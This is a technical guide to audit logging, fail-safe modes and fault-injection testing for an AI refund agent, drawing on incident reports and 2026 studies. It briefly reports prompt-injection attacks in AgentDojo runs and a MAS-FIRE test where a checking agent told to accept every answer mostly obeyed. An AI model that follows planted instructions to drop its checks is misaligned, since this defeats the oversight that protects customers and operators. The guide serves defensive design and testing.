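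One remedy is to send people fewer requests. When a security check refuses an agent's action, the harness can explain why and let the agent try a permitted alternative. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks that contained an attack. Agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan, which would still leave 45 for staff. Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting retries according to how often the same kind of failure recurs, so that an agent that repeats a mistake reaches a person sooner than one that is making progress.

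The other remedy is to make each review easier to do well. A supervisor should see the amount, the customer's evidence and any earlier refunds on one screen, with order data from a source other than the agent. Where the planted errors show that supervisors add nothing, the retailer can also replace approval with a lower limit or a check in code.

When the supervisor has finished, the agent shouldn't resume from its old checkpoint, because that checkpoint doesn't include her work. The harness should lock the order while she works on it, record what she did under the same refund and approval, and then start a new run that reads the current state. Otherwise the agent may resume an hour later and carry out its saved plan to pay $140.

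## What to do when logging itself fails

In February 2026, a customer's report led OpenAI to discover that it had been losing audit log entries for its API platform. These logs record administrative changes, such as who created an access key or added a user. In its write-up, OpenAI traces the loss to November 2025, when its engineers split a large service into smaller ones. They did not set one configuration value correctly, so one of the new services dropped its audit events.

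Nobody at OpenAI noticed the logging failure for about three months. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring of the same logging path, and the company had no alert for a drop in the number of events. Its engineers deployed a fix 2 hours and 17 minutes after the company opened an incident on 19 February.

The lost entries were harder to restore. The fault affected 18 types of event, and OpenAI could rebuild the entries only from data in other systems. The rebuilt entries don't identify who made each change or from which internet address, because OpenAI had kept those details nowhere else. A customer investigating a stolen key might learn that someone created it in January, but not who. For some types of event, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item.

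OpenAI has since made logging errors visible to its monitoring and added a check for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also adding the identity behind each change to its main database, as a second source.

### When monitoring causes the outage

Monitoring software can bring down the system it observes. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements from its clusters, the groups of machines that run its products. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service caused every machine in a cluster to send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's control system. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines did this at once, and the control systems failed. Services could then no longer find one another, and all of OpenAI's products were degraded or unavailable for up to 4 hours and 22 minutes.

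Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but to remove the new service they needed the control system it had overloaded. An earlier test had found no problem because the test cluster was too small.

The new service collected performance data rather than audit entries, but an audit logger running on every machine could cause the same kind of failure. The retailer should limit how many requests the logger can make and install it on a few machines at a time. Its engineers also need a way to switch the logger off that still works when everything else is overloaded.

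### Acting without a record or refusing to act

When a log fails, the system can continue without it, refuse the actions it would have logged, or shut down. Microsoft's SQL Server database offers all three. Its documentation, *CREATE SERVER AUDIT*, recommends continuing when keeping the database running matters more than a complete audit, and refusing when the audit matters more. The default is to continue, so actions can go unrecorded unless the operator changes the setting.

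HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault answers a request only if it can record the request in at least one log, because ignoring logging failures would give attackers an opening. An intruder could fill the log's disk and then steal passwords without leaving a record. But this strict rule also lets anyone who can fill the disk stop the service.

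A second log helps only if the first one fails promptly. If a write to one of Vault's logs hangs, Vault waits for it even when the others work. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that staff can't fix this by adding another log, because Vault can't process that request either. The retailer's harness should give up on a log write after a second or two and use a backup that is already running.

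*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers use language models. The gateway rejects requests when it can't check permissions, but keeps handling them when the service that collects measurements fails. Continuing without measurements is sensible, but an audit log needs stricter treatment.

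NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) covers logging failures in control AU-5, which has five optional enhancements. The table summarises the AU-5 text on the CSF Tools website and suggests how the retailer could apply it.

| Part of AU-5 | Requirement | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base control | Alert chosen staff within a set time, and take any further action the organisation has chosen | Page an engineer within five minutes |
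| (1) Capacity warning | Warn staff when log storage reaches a set percentage | Warn at 50% |
| (2) Real-time alerts | Alert staff immediately to chosen failures | Alert if a payment has no log entry |
| (3) Traffic thresholds | Delay or reject network traffic beyond what the log can hold | Delay new runs |
| (4) Shutdown on failure | Shut down fully or partly, or reduce service, unless another log is available | Move to read-only mode |
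| (5) Alternate logging | Provide a backup log | Write to a local file |

All three of NIST's security baselines include the base control, but only the strictest includes the first two enhancements, and none includes the other three. An organisation can therefore comply with the base control just by sending an alert. NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-15 Alternate Audit Logging Capability*, allows the backup log to hold only a subset of the usual record.

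The right response depends on the action. The next table assumes that the main log and its backup have both failed.

| Action | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Continue briefly and leave a gap marker | It changes nothing, and customers still get an answer |
| Email a customer | Save a draft | A short delay costs little |
| Pay a refund, delete data or change a permission | Refuse | Nobody could later establish who authorised it |
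| Withdraw a credential or stop a payment | Act immediately and record it afterwards | Waiting for the log would prolong the harm |

A *gap marker* is a short note, in a separate file, that an action ran without a normal record. If the harness can't write even that, it should pause the agent. Lookups also need stricter rules when the data is sensitive. For example, a clinic's agent shouldn't open patients' files without a record unless a delay would endanger someone.

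Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a similar split in software that approves agents' tool calls. He shut down its database, its cache or the approval software while agents were making calls. Under the strict setting, the software's client refused 364 calls, and every call that ran had a recorded approval. Under the permissive setting, 103 calls ran with only a gap marker. The permissive setting is the default, so the retailer would have to choose the strict one for payments.

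### Recording the intention before acting

A crash can happen after a payment but before its log entry is written, so the harness should save what it is about to do, act, and then save the result. Databases use a similar method, called write-ahead logging, and can repair their own data from the log after a crash. Recovery is harder for agents because, as *LogAct* (2026) points out, they act on outside systems and have no predefined way to undo or repeat their actions.

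For the $140 refund, a crash can leave the log in three different states.

| When the harness crashes | Has the customer been paid? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intention | No | Nothing |
| After it saves the intention, before it sends the request | No | Intention only |
| After the service pays, before the harness saves the result | Yes | Intention only |
| After it saves the result | Yes | Intention and result |

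The two middle rows look the same in the log, so when an intention has no recorded result, the outcome is unknown. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) labels such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or stops until a person has resolved it.

The refund agent's harness can usually resolve the question by asking the payment service about the idempotency key saved with the intention:

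- If the service has made the payment, the harness records the result and notes that it recovered it after a crash.
- If the service has no such payment, the harness checks that the approval is still valid and sends the request again with the same key.
- If the service can't tell, the harness blocks other refunds on the order and alerts staff.

The key has to reach the payment service. *Janus* (2026) saves each proposed action before releasing it and stores a key in its own records, but one of its components doesn't forward the key to the tool. If the tool crashes at the wrong moment, it may receive the same call twice.

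Idempotency keys prevent duplicates but don't show what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted actions after they had taken effect but before the software had recorded them as complete. With keys and a log, there were no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained uncertain. Adding a check of the outside system resolved all of them. That system was a small test database, so the retailer should expect some real payments to need a person to resolve them.

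The log can also fail after a payment even if nothing crashes. When Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the software would not mark them complete. Leaving them unresolved is better than recording a guess, but it creates work for staff. The harness should list every intention that still has no result after ten minutes.

An auditor also shouldn't treat a logged approval as proof that the action ran. In Shaw's main tests, the log contained 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. A strict client would have refused those calls, even though many are marked as allowed in the log.

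### Waiting for the log or writing in the background

The logged intention protects the retailer only if it survives the crash. Software often reports an entry as written while it is still in memory, and writes it to disk a moment later. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* defines "written" in this weaker sense, so its log entries should survive a harness crash but might not survive a power cut.

Shaw repeatedly killed the database that held the log, with and without making the software wait for the disk. When it waited, no approval was missing in any of 70 runs, 65 of which had a planted fault. When it did not wait, five runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received. The hash chain still passed verification every time, because the lost entries were the newest. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test power cuts.

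*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports that waiting for the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,200 requests a second to 242. The refund agent can easily work within these limits. Waiting at all 40 events would add 0.64 seconds to a run, and even at ten times its average rate, the agent would produce only 46 events a second.

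A slow network is a bigger problem. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between the software and its database, the software delivered about one decision a second, although clients were requesting 30. Each decision needed several round trips, and other decisions had to wait.

The retailer can avoid most of this delay by having the harness wait only for the write to a disk on the same machine, then copy the entries to the central log in the background. If the machine is destroyed before the copy finishes, the newest entries are lost. For payments above $100, the harness could also wait for a second machine to confirm that it has recorded the intention.

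Lookups don't need to wait for their audit records to reach disk. SQL Server by default allows a one-second delay before it processes audit entries. With the same delay and its average event rate, the refund agent would lose the records of about five events in a crash. Beshane's software returns a signed receipt showing whether each record is on disk, so the harness can require that confirmation before a payment and skip it for a lookup.

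### How long a local buffer lasts

The file on the local disk also serves as a buffer when the central log is unreachable. The agent averages 4.6 events a second at 524 bytes each, or 2.4 KB of metadata a second. The buffer should be large enough for a busy period, since outages often coincide with heavy traffic.

| What the buffer holds | How long 1 GB lasts at the average rate | At ten times the average rate |
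|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 4.8 days | 11 hours |
| Metadata and full text | 5.7 hours | 34 minutes |

If the retailer wants to keep the text for 11 hours at the higher rate, it needs about 20 GB, which is still cheap. It should reserve the space in advance so that other programs can't fill it. The agent must not have permission to edit the file. The harness should also keep publishing the log's roots during the outage, if it can, because otherwise someone with access to the machine could rewrite the waiting entries.

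The harness should alert staff at the first failed copy and reduce the agent's powers before the buffer is full. With a metadata buffer of 1 GB, it could use these limits:

| Buffer used | Time left at ten times the average rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 hours | Alert a second engineer |
| 80% | 2.3 hours | Move to read-only mode |
| 95% | 34 minutes | Pause new runs |

The last 5% is for finishing or cancelling refunds already in progress and for recording the change of mode. Even 350 unfinished runs, ten times the usual number, would need only about 7 MB.

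Without such limits, what happens depends on the software's default. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking permissions, discards its oldest decisions when its buffer is full. In an audit log, the oldest entries may be the ones that show how an incident began.

When the central log returns, the harness should copy the waiting entries gradually. A full 1 GB buffer holds about 1.9 million entries. One hash chain in Shaw's tests accepted about 77 entries a second, so copying them one at a time would take nearly seven hours. Writing them in batches would be faster. Each entry should keep its original timestamp and show when it reached the central log.

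### Finding entries that never arrived

The harness should number each event when it happens, before sending it to the log, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing event. For example, events 26 and 28 of a run might arrive without event 27. This doesn't work if the central log assigns the numbers on arrival, because a lost event never receives one. The final entry of each run should state the total number of events, so that a loss near the end can also be detected. Detecting a run that left no entries requires a separate count of runs.

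A *heartbeat* is an entry that the harness writes at a fixed interval, even when the agent is idle. If the harness writes one every minute and two in a row fail to arrive, the logging path is probably broken. The heartbeat has to use the same path as real events. At OpenAI, a heartbeat from another service could have continued while the faulty service dropped everything. Sequence numbers alone might also have missed that fault, because no later event arrived to reveal the gap.

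Alerts on the number of events catch large losses but not small ones. The retailer should count each type of event separately, since a complete loss of approval entries would hardly change a total of 400,000 events a day. Even then, if the agent pays 3,000 refunds on an average day, random variation will often change that number by 50 or more, so a fault that lost 1% of payment entries, or 30 a day, would not stand out.

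To find the 30 missing entries, the retailer needs an independent record of refunds, such as the payment provider's list. Software can compare that list with the log every hour, after allowing a few minutes for late entries. It should match individual refund references as well as totals, because 30 duplicate entries could make the totals agree even when 30 others are missing. Shaw found his seven lost decisions by comparing the log with what each client had received.

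When the retailer finds a gap in the log, it should add an entry that gives the period, the types of event affected and the cause. It can then add reconstructed entries at the end of the log, without changing the old ones. Each reconstructed entry should identify its source and list the fields that nobody could recover. Otherwise an auditor might take an empty approval field as evidence that nobody approved the refund.

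## Testing the log and the fallbacks

Most of the retailer's safeguards will run only when something breaks, so it needs to test them beforehand. It can do this through *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a known failure. For example, an engineer disconnects the fraud check, then checks whether the agent switched to the right fallback mode and whether the log shows why. Because she knows what failed and when, she can compare the log with what actually happened, which is seldom possible after a real incident.

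Testing the log and the fallbacks by waiting for real failures would take too long. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults in messages between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce that way.

The usual method is to put a small program between the harness and a tool to delay, block or alter the tool's replies. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can do this to tool calls, model calls and messages between agents. The software saves matching traces of the normal and faulty runs, but engineers still have to compare the two themselves.

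### A fault mix taken from bug reports

Test designers often choose faults by hand, as they did for ToolMaze. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, took theirs from public bug reports. Their software, MCP-Injector, works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They built the mix in four steps:

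1. They collected 103,166 discussion threads about bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer MCP tools.
2. They filtered out duplicates, build problems, threads in other languages and other unsuitable material, which left 57,240.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted each thread by type of failure and by how long the failure lasted. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand, and agreement was high.
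4. Most threads, 42,411, described no failure at all. Of the rest, 13,824 were clear enough to set the mix.

In the resulting mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit errors, 19.1% are wrong or malformed data, and 9.7% are long delays or missing replies. Permanent faults make up 91.3%. These figures measure how often developers reported each fault, not how often tools fail, because people seldom report a problem that clears up by itself.

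The researchers then ran 25 tasks with two models in three agent frameworks. They repeated each combination three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it installed but idle, and with faults. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. MCP-Injector made no significant difference to the scores when idle.

### Agents that finish but get it wrong

With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% without faults, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have noticed little of the drop in scores.

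GPT-4o mini gave the scores, and some are the opposite of what the retailer would want. One agent scored zero after telling the user that it couldn't search a map and offering to try another approach, which is close to what the refund agent should do in read-only mode. Another agent converted units from memory without calling its tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Some of the drop in scores therefore reflects sensible behaviour, so the retailer should mark its own tests by what the agent did rather than by how satisfying its answer was.

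The models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, and the smaller one finished 95.6%. About half of that gap also existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. The two models kept similar shares of their fault-free scores, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore too strong as a general claim about models.

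The frameworks differed more in what their agents did immediately after a failed call.

| Framework | Runs finished under faults | Tried another tool | Tried the same tool again | Stopped calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 95–97% | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 88–95% | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| MCP-Bench planner | 91–95% | 68% | 21% | 11% |

LangChain's agents also kept the largest share of their normal scores. However, agents in the MCP-Bench planner made more tool calls and so faced more faults, averaging 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's framework. The researchers say the evidence that frameworks matter more than model size is only suggestive, which seems right.

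In the reasoning examined, no agent worked out that a fault was permanent. The agents guessed that they had made a formatting error, changed a parameter and tried again, or switched to a similar tool. One wrote that it could stop but carried on. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 calls. One run used 52 tool calls and nearly 108,000 tokens. These results are more evidence that the harness should set the retry limit.

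The study provides little evidence about short outages, which circuit breakers are meant to handle, because only 9 of its 1,905 injected faults were intermittent or brief. It also covers just one family of models, and most of the tasks were easy when the tools worked. The retailer can use the same method but should base its mix of faults on its own incident records.

### Faults in groups of agents

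Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three groups of agents. MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed sequence to write software. In Table-Critic, one agent answers questions about tables and another checks the answers. Camel is a pair of agents that shop on a simulated website. The researchers took the tasks each group normally solved and measured what share it could still solve with a fault.

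How the agents were organised made a large difference. Unworkable plans cut MetaGPT's share to as little as 44% because each of its agents builds on the previous one's work, whereas Table-Critic's share stayed above 89%. When a message lost essential information, Camel fell to about 67%, but MetaGPT stayed above 90% because its agents could look the information up in a shared store. Duplicated and misdirected messages barely affected MetaGPT because ordinary code filters them out.

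A stronger model helped with some faults and made others worse.

| Injected fault | Group | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | MetaGPT | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| Unworkable plan | MetaGPT | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Conflicting roles | Table-Critic | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Instruction to trust every answer | Table-Critic | 6.3% | 70.6% |

In the last test, the researchers told the checking agent to accept every answer and then planted errors in the answers. GPT-5 usually obeyed. DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway, which saved the task, but designers can't rely on that behavior. Both models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may have changed, but important checks still belong in code, where a bad instruction can't turn them off.

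*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) also found that resilience depends on how the agents are organized. When some agents made deliberate mistakes, performance fell by 5.5% in groups where one agent directed two others, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an agent to review messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors.

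The retailer's chat agent passes requests to its refund agent without review. A useful test would change one digit of the order number between the two agents. The harness should refuse the refund because the order belongs to another customer.

### Records that look complete

A log also needs tests of its own, because a well-formed record can lack the one fact that an investigator needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, showed what this does to automatic checks. In their replay study, mentioned earlier, they tested recorded runs against rules such as this one:

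`□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))`

One rule requires that someone approve each destructive action before an agent takes it. Similar rules cover payments, messages and other risky actions. On AgentDojo, a public set of runs that includes attacks, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so no action could satisfy a rule, and the software flagged every action of a risky type. In banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. If the retailer's log also lacked approvals, the software would raise a false alarm for each of the 300 large refunds that supervisors properly approve every day. The rules themselves were sound. In another set of records, one agent confirmed a deletion before carrying it out, and the software correctly raised no alarm.

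*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how often a simple check accepts a record that can't be used to answer the question at hand. It has 64 invented cases in eight record formats. Each format has one complete record and seven with a defect, such as a missing policy, a missing delegation or two conflicting identities.

A check that looked only for a trace and one that looked for a valid data format each accepted 48 inadequate records, or 75% of all cases. A check for a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, accepted 32 inadequate records (50%). Two stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases.

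These percentages largely reflect how Solozobov built the cases, and they don't show how many real logs are inadequate. Seven-eighths of the records are defective, and each check accepted either all eight examples of a given defect or none. His own scoring software accepted no defective records, but it judged individual facts correctly only 56.25% of the time, so operators can't yet rely on it to identify what is missing.

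The method is still worth adopting. The retailer can copy its log, remove the policy version from some entries, change the approver in others, and see whether its own completeness check detects the changes.

Investigators also have to find the right entries. In the searches described earlier, Bindschaedler and colleagues avoided the irrelevant results of text search by using structured fields. They could also trace the whole chain from a planted instruction to the harmful action in the structured log, but not in the plain log, because nothing linked its entries. A fairer test would use an investigator who, unlike the researchers, doesn't already know what happened.

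### How well software finds the cause

On the Who&When benchmark, the best early method found the step that caused a failure in only 14.2% of cases, as mentioned earlier. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have since reached 52.7%. They look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed, in three stages:

1. A model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones.
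2. It marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected.
3. It compares the candidates and picks the decisive one.

In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film in the table, and at step 19 the group gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16.

The next table compares DeFA with the three early methods, which Deng and colleagues ran again on newer models.

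| Benchmark | Best early method with a newer model | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184 failures) | 37.5% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text records) | 71.7% | 80.3% |

Better models therefore account for much of the progress since the 14.2% result. DeFA found the responsible agent, which is easier than finding the exact step, in 72.3% of the Who&When cases. The poor TRAIL results mentioned earlier date from 2025, and Deng and colleagues did not test DeFA on TRAIL.

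Researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, and every method does much better on it than on the original benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a team that finds every cause in a drill will do less well after a real incident. DeFA also has to infer the links between steps. If the log records those links, as in Shah and Kathrotia's tests, investigators don't have to infer them.

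A tool that is right about half the time is useful for choosing where the retailer should start reading the log, but it isn't accurate enough to decide who pays for a mistake.

### Six tests for the refund agent

The retailer should run its tests on a separate copy of the system, with invented customers and the payment provider's test mode, so that no real money moves. The plan below covers all five modes.

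| Injected fault | Expected mode | What the log must show | Time limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud service returns an error to every call | Read-only | Failed calls, breaker opening, mode change and its trigger | 5 minutes | No refund without a fraud result |
| The order database answers but stops updating | Approval required | Failed freshness checks, mode change | 5 minutes | No unapproved refund after the mode change |
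| The harness crashes just after a payment | Full operation | Intention, recovered result, payment reference | 10 minutes | Exactly one payment |
| The main log and its backup reject every entry | Read-only | Gap markers, and later an entry with the period and cause | 2 seconds | No payment without a saved intention |
| Replies come from an untested version of the model | Drafts only | Old and new versions, mode change | Before the next payment | No payment with the agent's credential |
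| The log loses one payment entry | Paused | Missing payment reference, mode change, who restored service | 70 minutes | Agent stays paused until a named person restores it |

The 70 minutes allow for an hourly comparison with the payment provider's list and ten minutes for late entries.

The stale-data test would expose a mistake in the design suggested earlier, where the circuit breaker counts a failed freshness check as one failed call. The agent makes about seven lookups a minute, and all of them appear to succeed even when the data are old. One failed check a minute adds only two or three failures to any 20 calls, so a breaker that opens at five would probably stay closed. The freshness check needs its own trigger, such as three failures in a row.

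One successful test proves little. If a crash leads to a double payment 1% of the time, the retailer needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can run the tests overnight, stopping the harness at a slightly different moment each time.

The retailer should also run the same traffic with the injection software installed but idle, as Iannillo and colleagues did. If the agent leaves full operation during this run, either the test equipment is interfering or a trigger is too sensitive. Some tests should use ten times the normal traffic, since OpenAI's 2024 outage came from a fault that had not appeared in its small test cluster.

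MCP-Injector labels the replies it alters so that anyone reading the log can distinguish a test from a real fault. The retailer needs such labels too, or an auditor may later investigate an outage that never happened. The harness should remove the label before passing the reply to the model, because the model may behave differently if its input reveals the test.

The retailer should repeat the whole plan whenever it changes the model, the harness or a refund rule.

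### An investigation by someone who was not there

These tests show whether the expected entries exist, but not whether an outsider can understand them. A week after a drill, the retailer should give the log, the published roots and the software that checks them to an investigator from another department who took no part in the drill. The investigator may not talk to the engineers or see the test schedule.

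Suppose the drill included the $140 refund at 14:32, and the engineers cut off the fraud check at 15:00.

| Question | Correct answer | Where the log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to order 58213? | The agent refunded $140, once | Execution, effects and payment reference |
| Why did the agent refuse a similar refund at 15:20? | It had been in read-only mode since 15:03 because the fraud check was down | Mode-change entry |
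| Did the $140 refund follow the rules? | Yes, a supervisor approved it 27 seconds before the payment | Policy version, approval and times |
| Who requested and approved it? | The chat agent passed on the customer's request, and supervisor 114 approved it | Delegation and approval |
| Has anyone changed the payment entry since? | No | Inclusion proof and published root |

The organisers should also tamper with part of the investigator's copy. In one case they could delete the policy version, so that the only correct answer to the third question is that the log doesn't show it. In another they could change the approver's number. The investigator will need the checking software to spot the change, since people who relied on reading alone missed most altered records in the experiment described earlier.

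Each answer is marked correct, "the log does not show this", or wrong. A wrong answer is the worst result, because a real auditor might accuse the wrong supervisor. A reasonable pass mark is to finish within two hours with no wrong answers and no gaps except the ones the organisers made. At least three people should try it separately. If two of them can't find the mode change, the retailer should fix the log before blaming the investigators.

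### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose an *Auditability Card*, a standard summary of how auditable an agent system is. The retailer's card could have one row for each of their five properties. The results here are invented.

| Property | Result | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | All 90,000 payments in a month matched the provider's list | Does not cover gift cards |
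| Lifecycle coverage | 296 of 300 test runs had every start and end marker | Four crashed runs have no end marker |
| Policy checkability | Software can check 11 of 12 rules | A person must check the rule on disclosing customers' details |
| Responsibility attribution | 98% of refunds trace back to whoever asked for them | Requests by telephone have no delegation record |
| Evidence integrity | Signed roots, published every 100 events | An intruder could rewrite about the last 22 seconds |

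Below the table, the card should state the model and harness versions, the date, who ran the tests, and the result of each injected fault, including those the agent failed. It should give counts wherever possible, because a customer's lawyer can learn much more from "296 of 300" than from a tick beside "lifecycle coverage".

A card can look complete when it isn't. Eight of DEMM-Bench's cases contained compliance documents but no record of what the agent did, and the data-format check accepted all eight. An auditor who receives the retailer's card should therefore pick a few refunds at random and ask to see their log entries.
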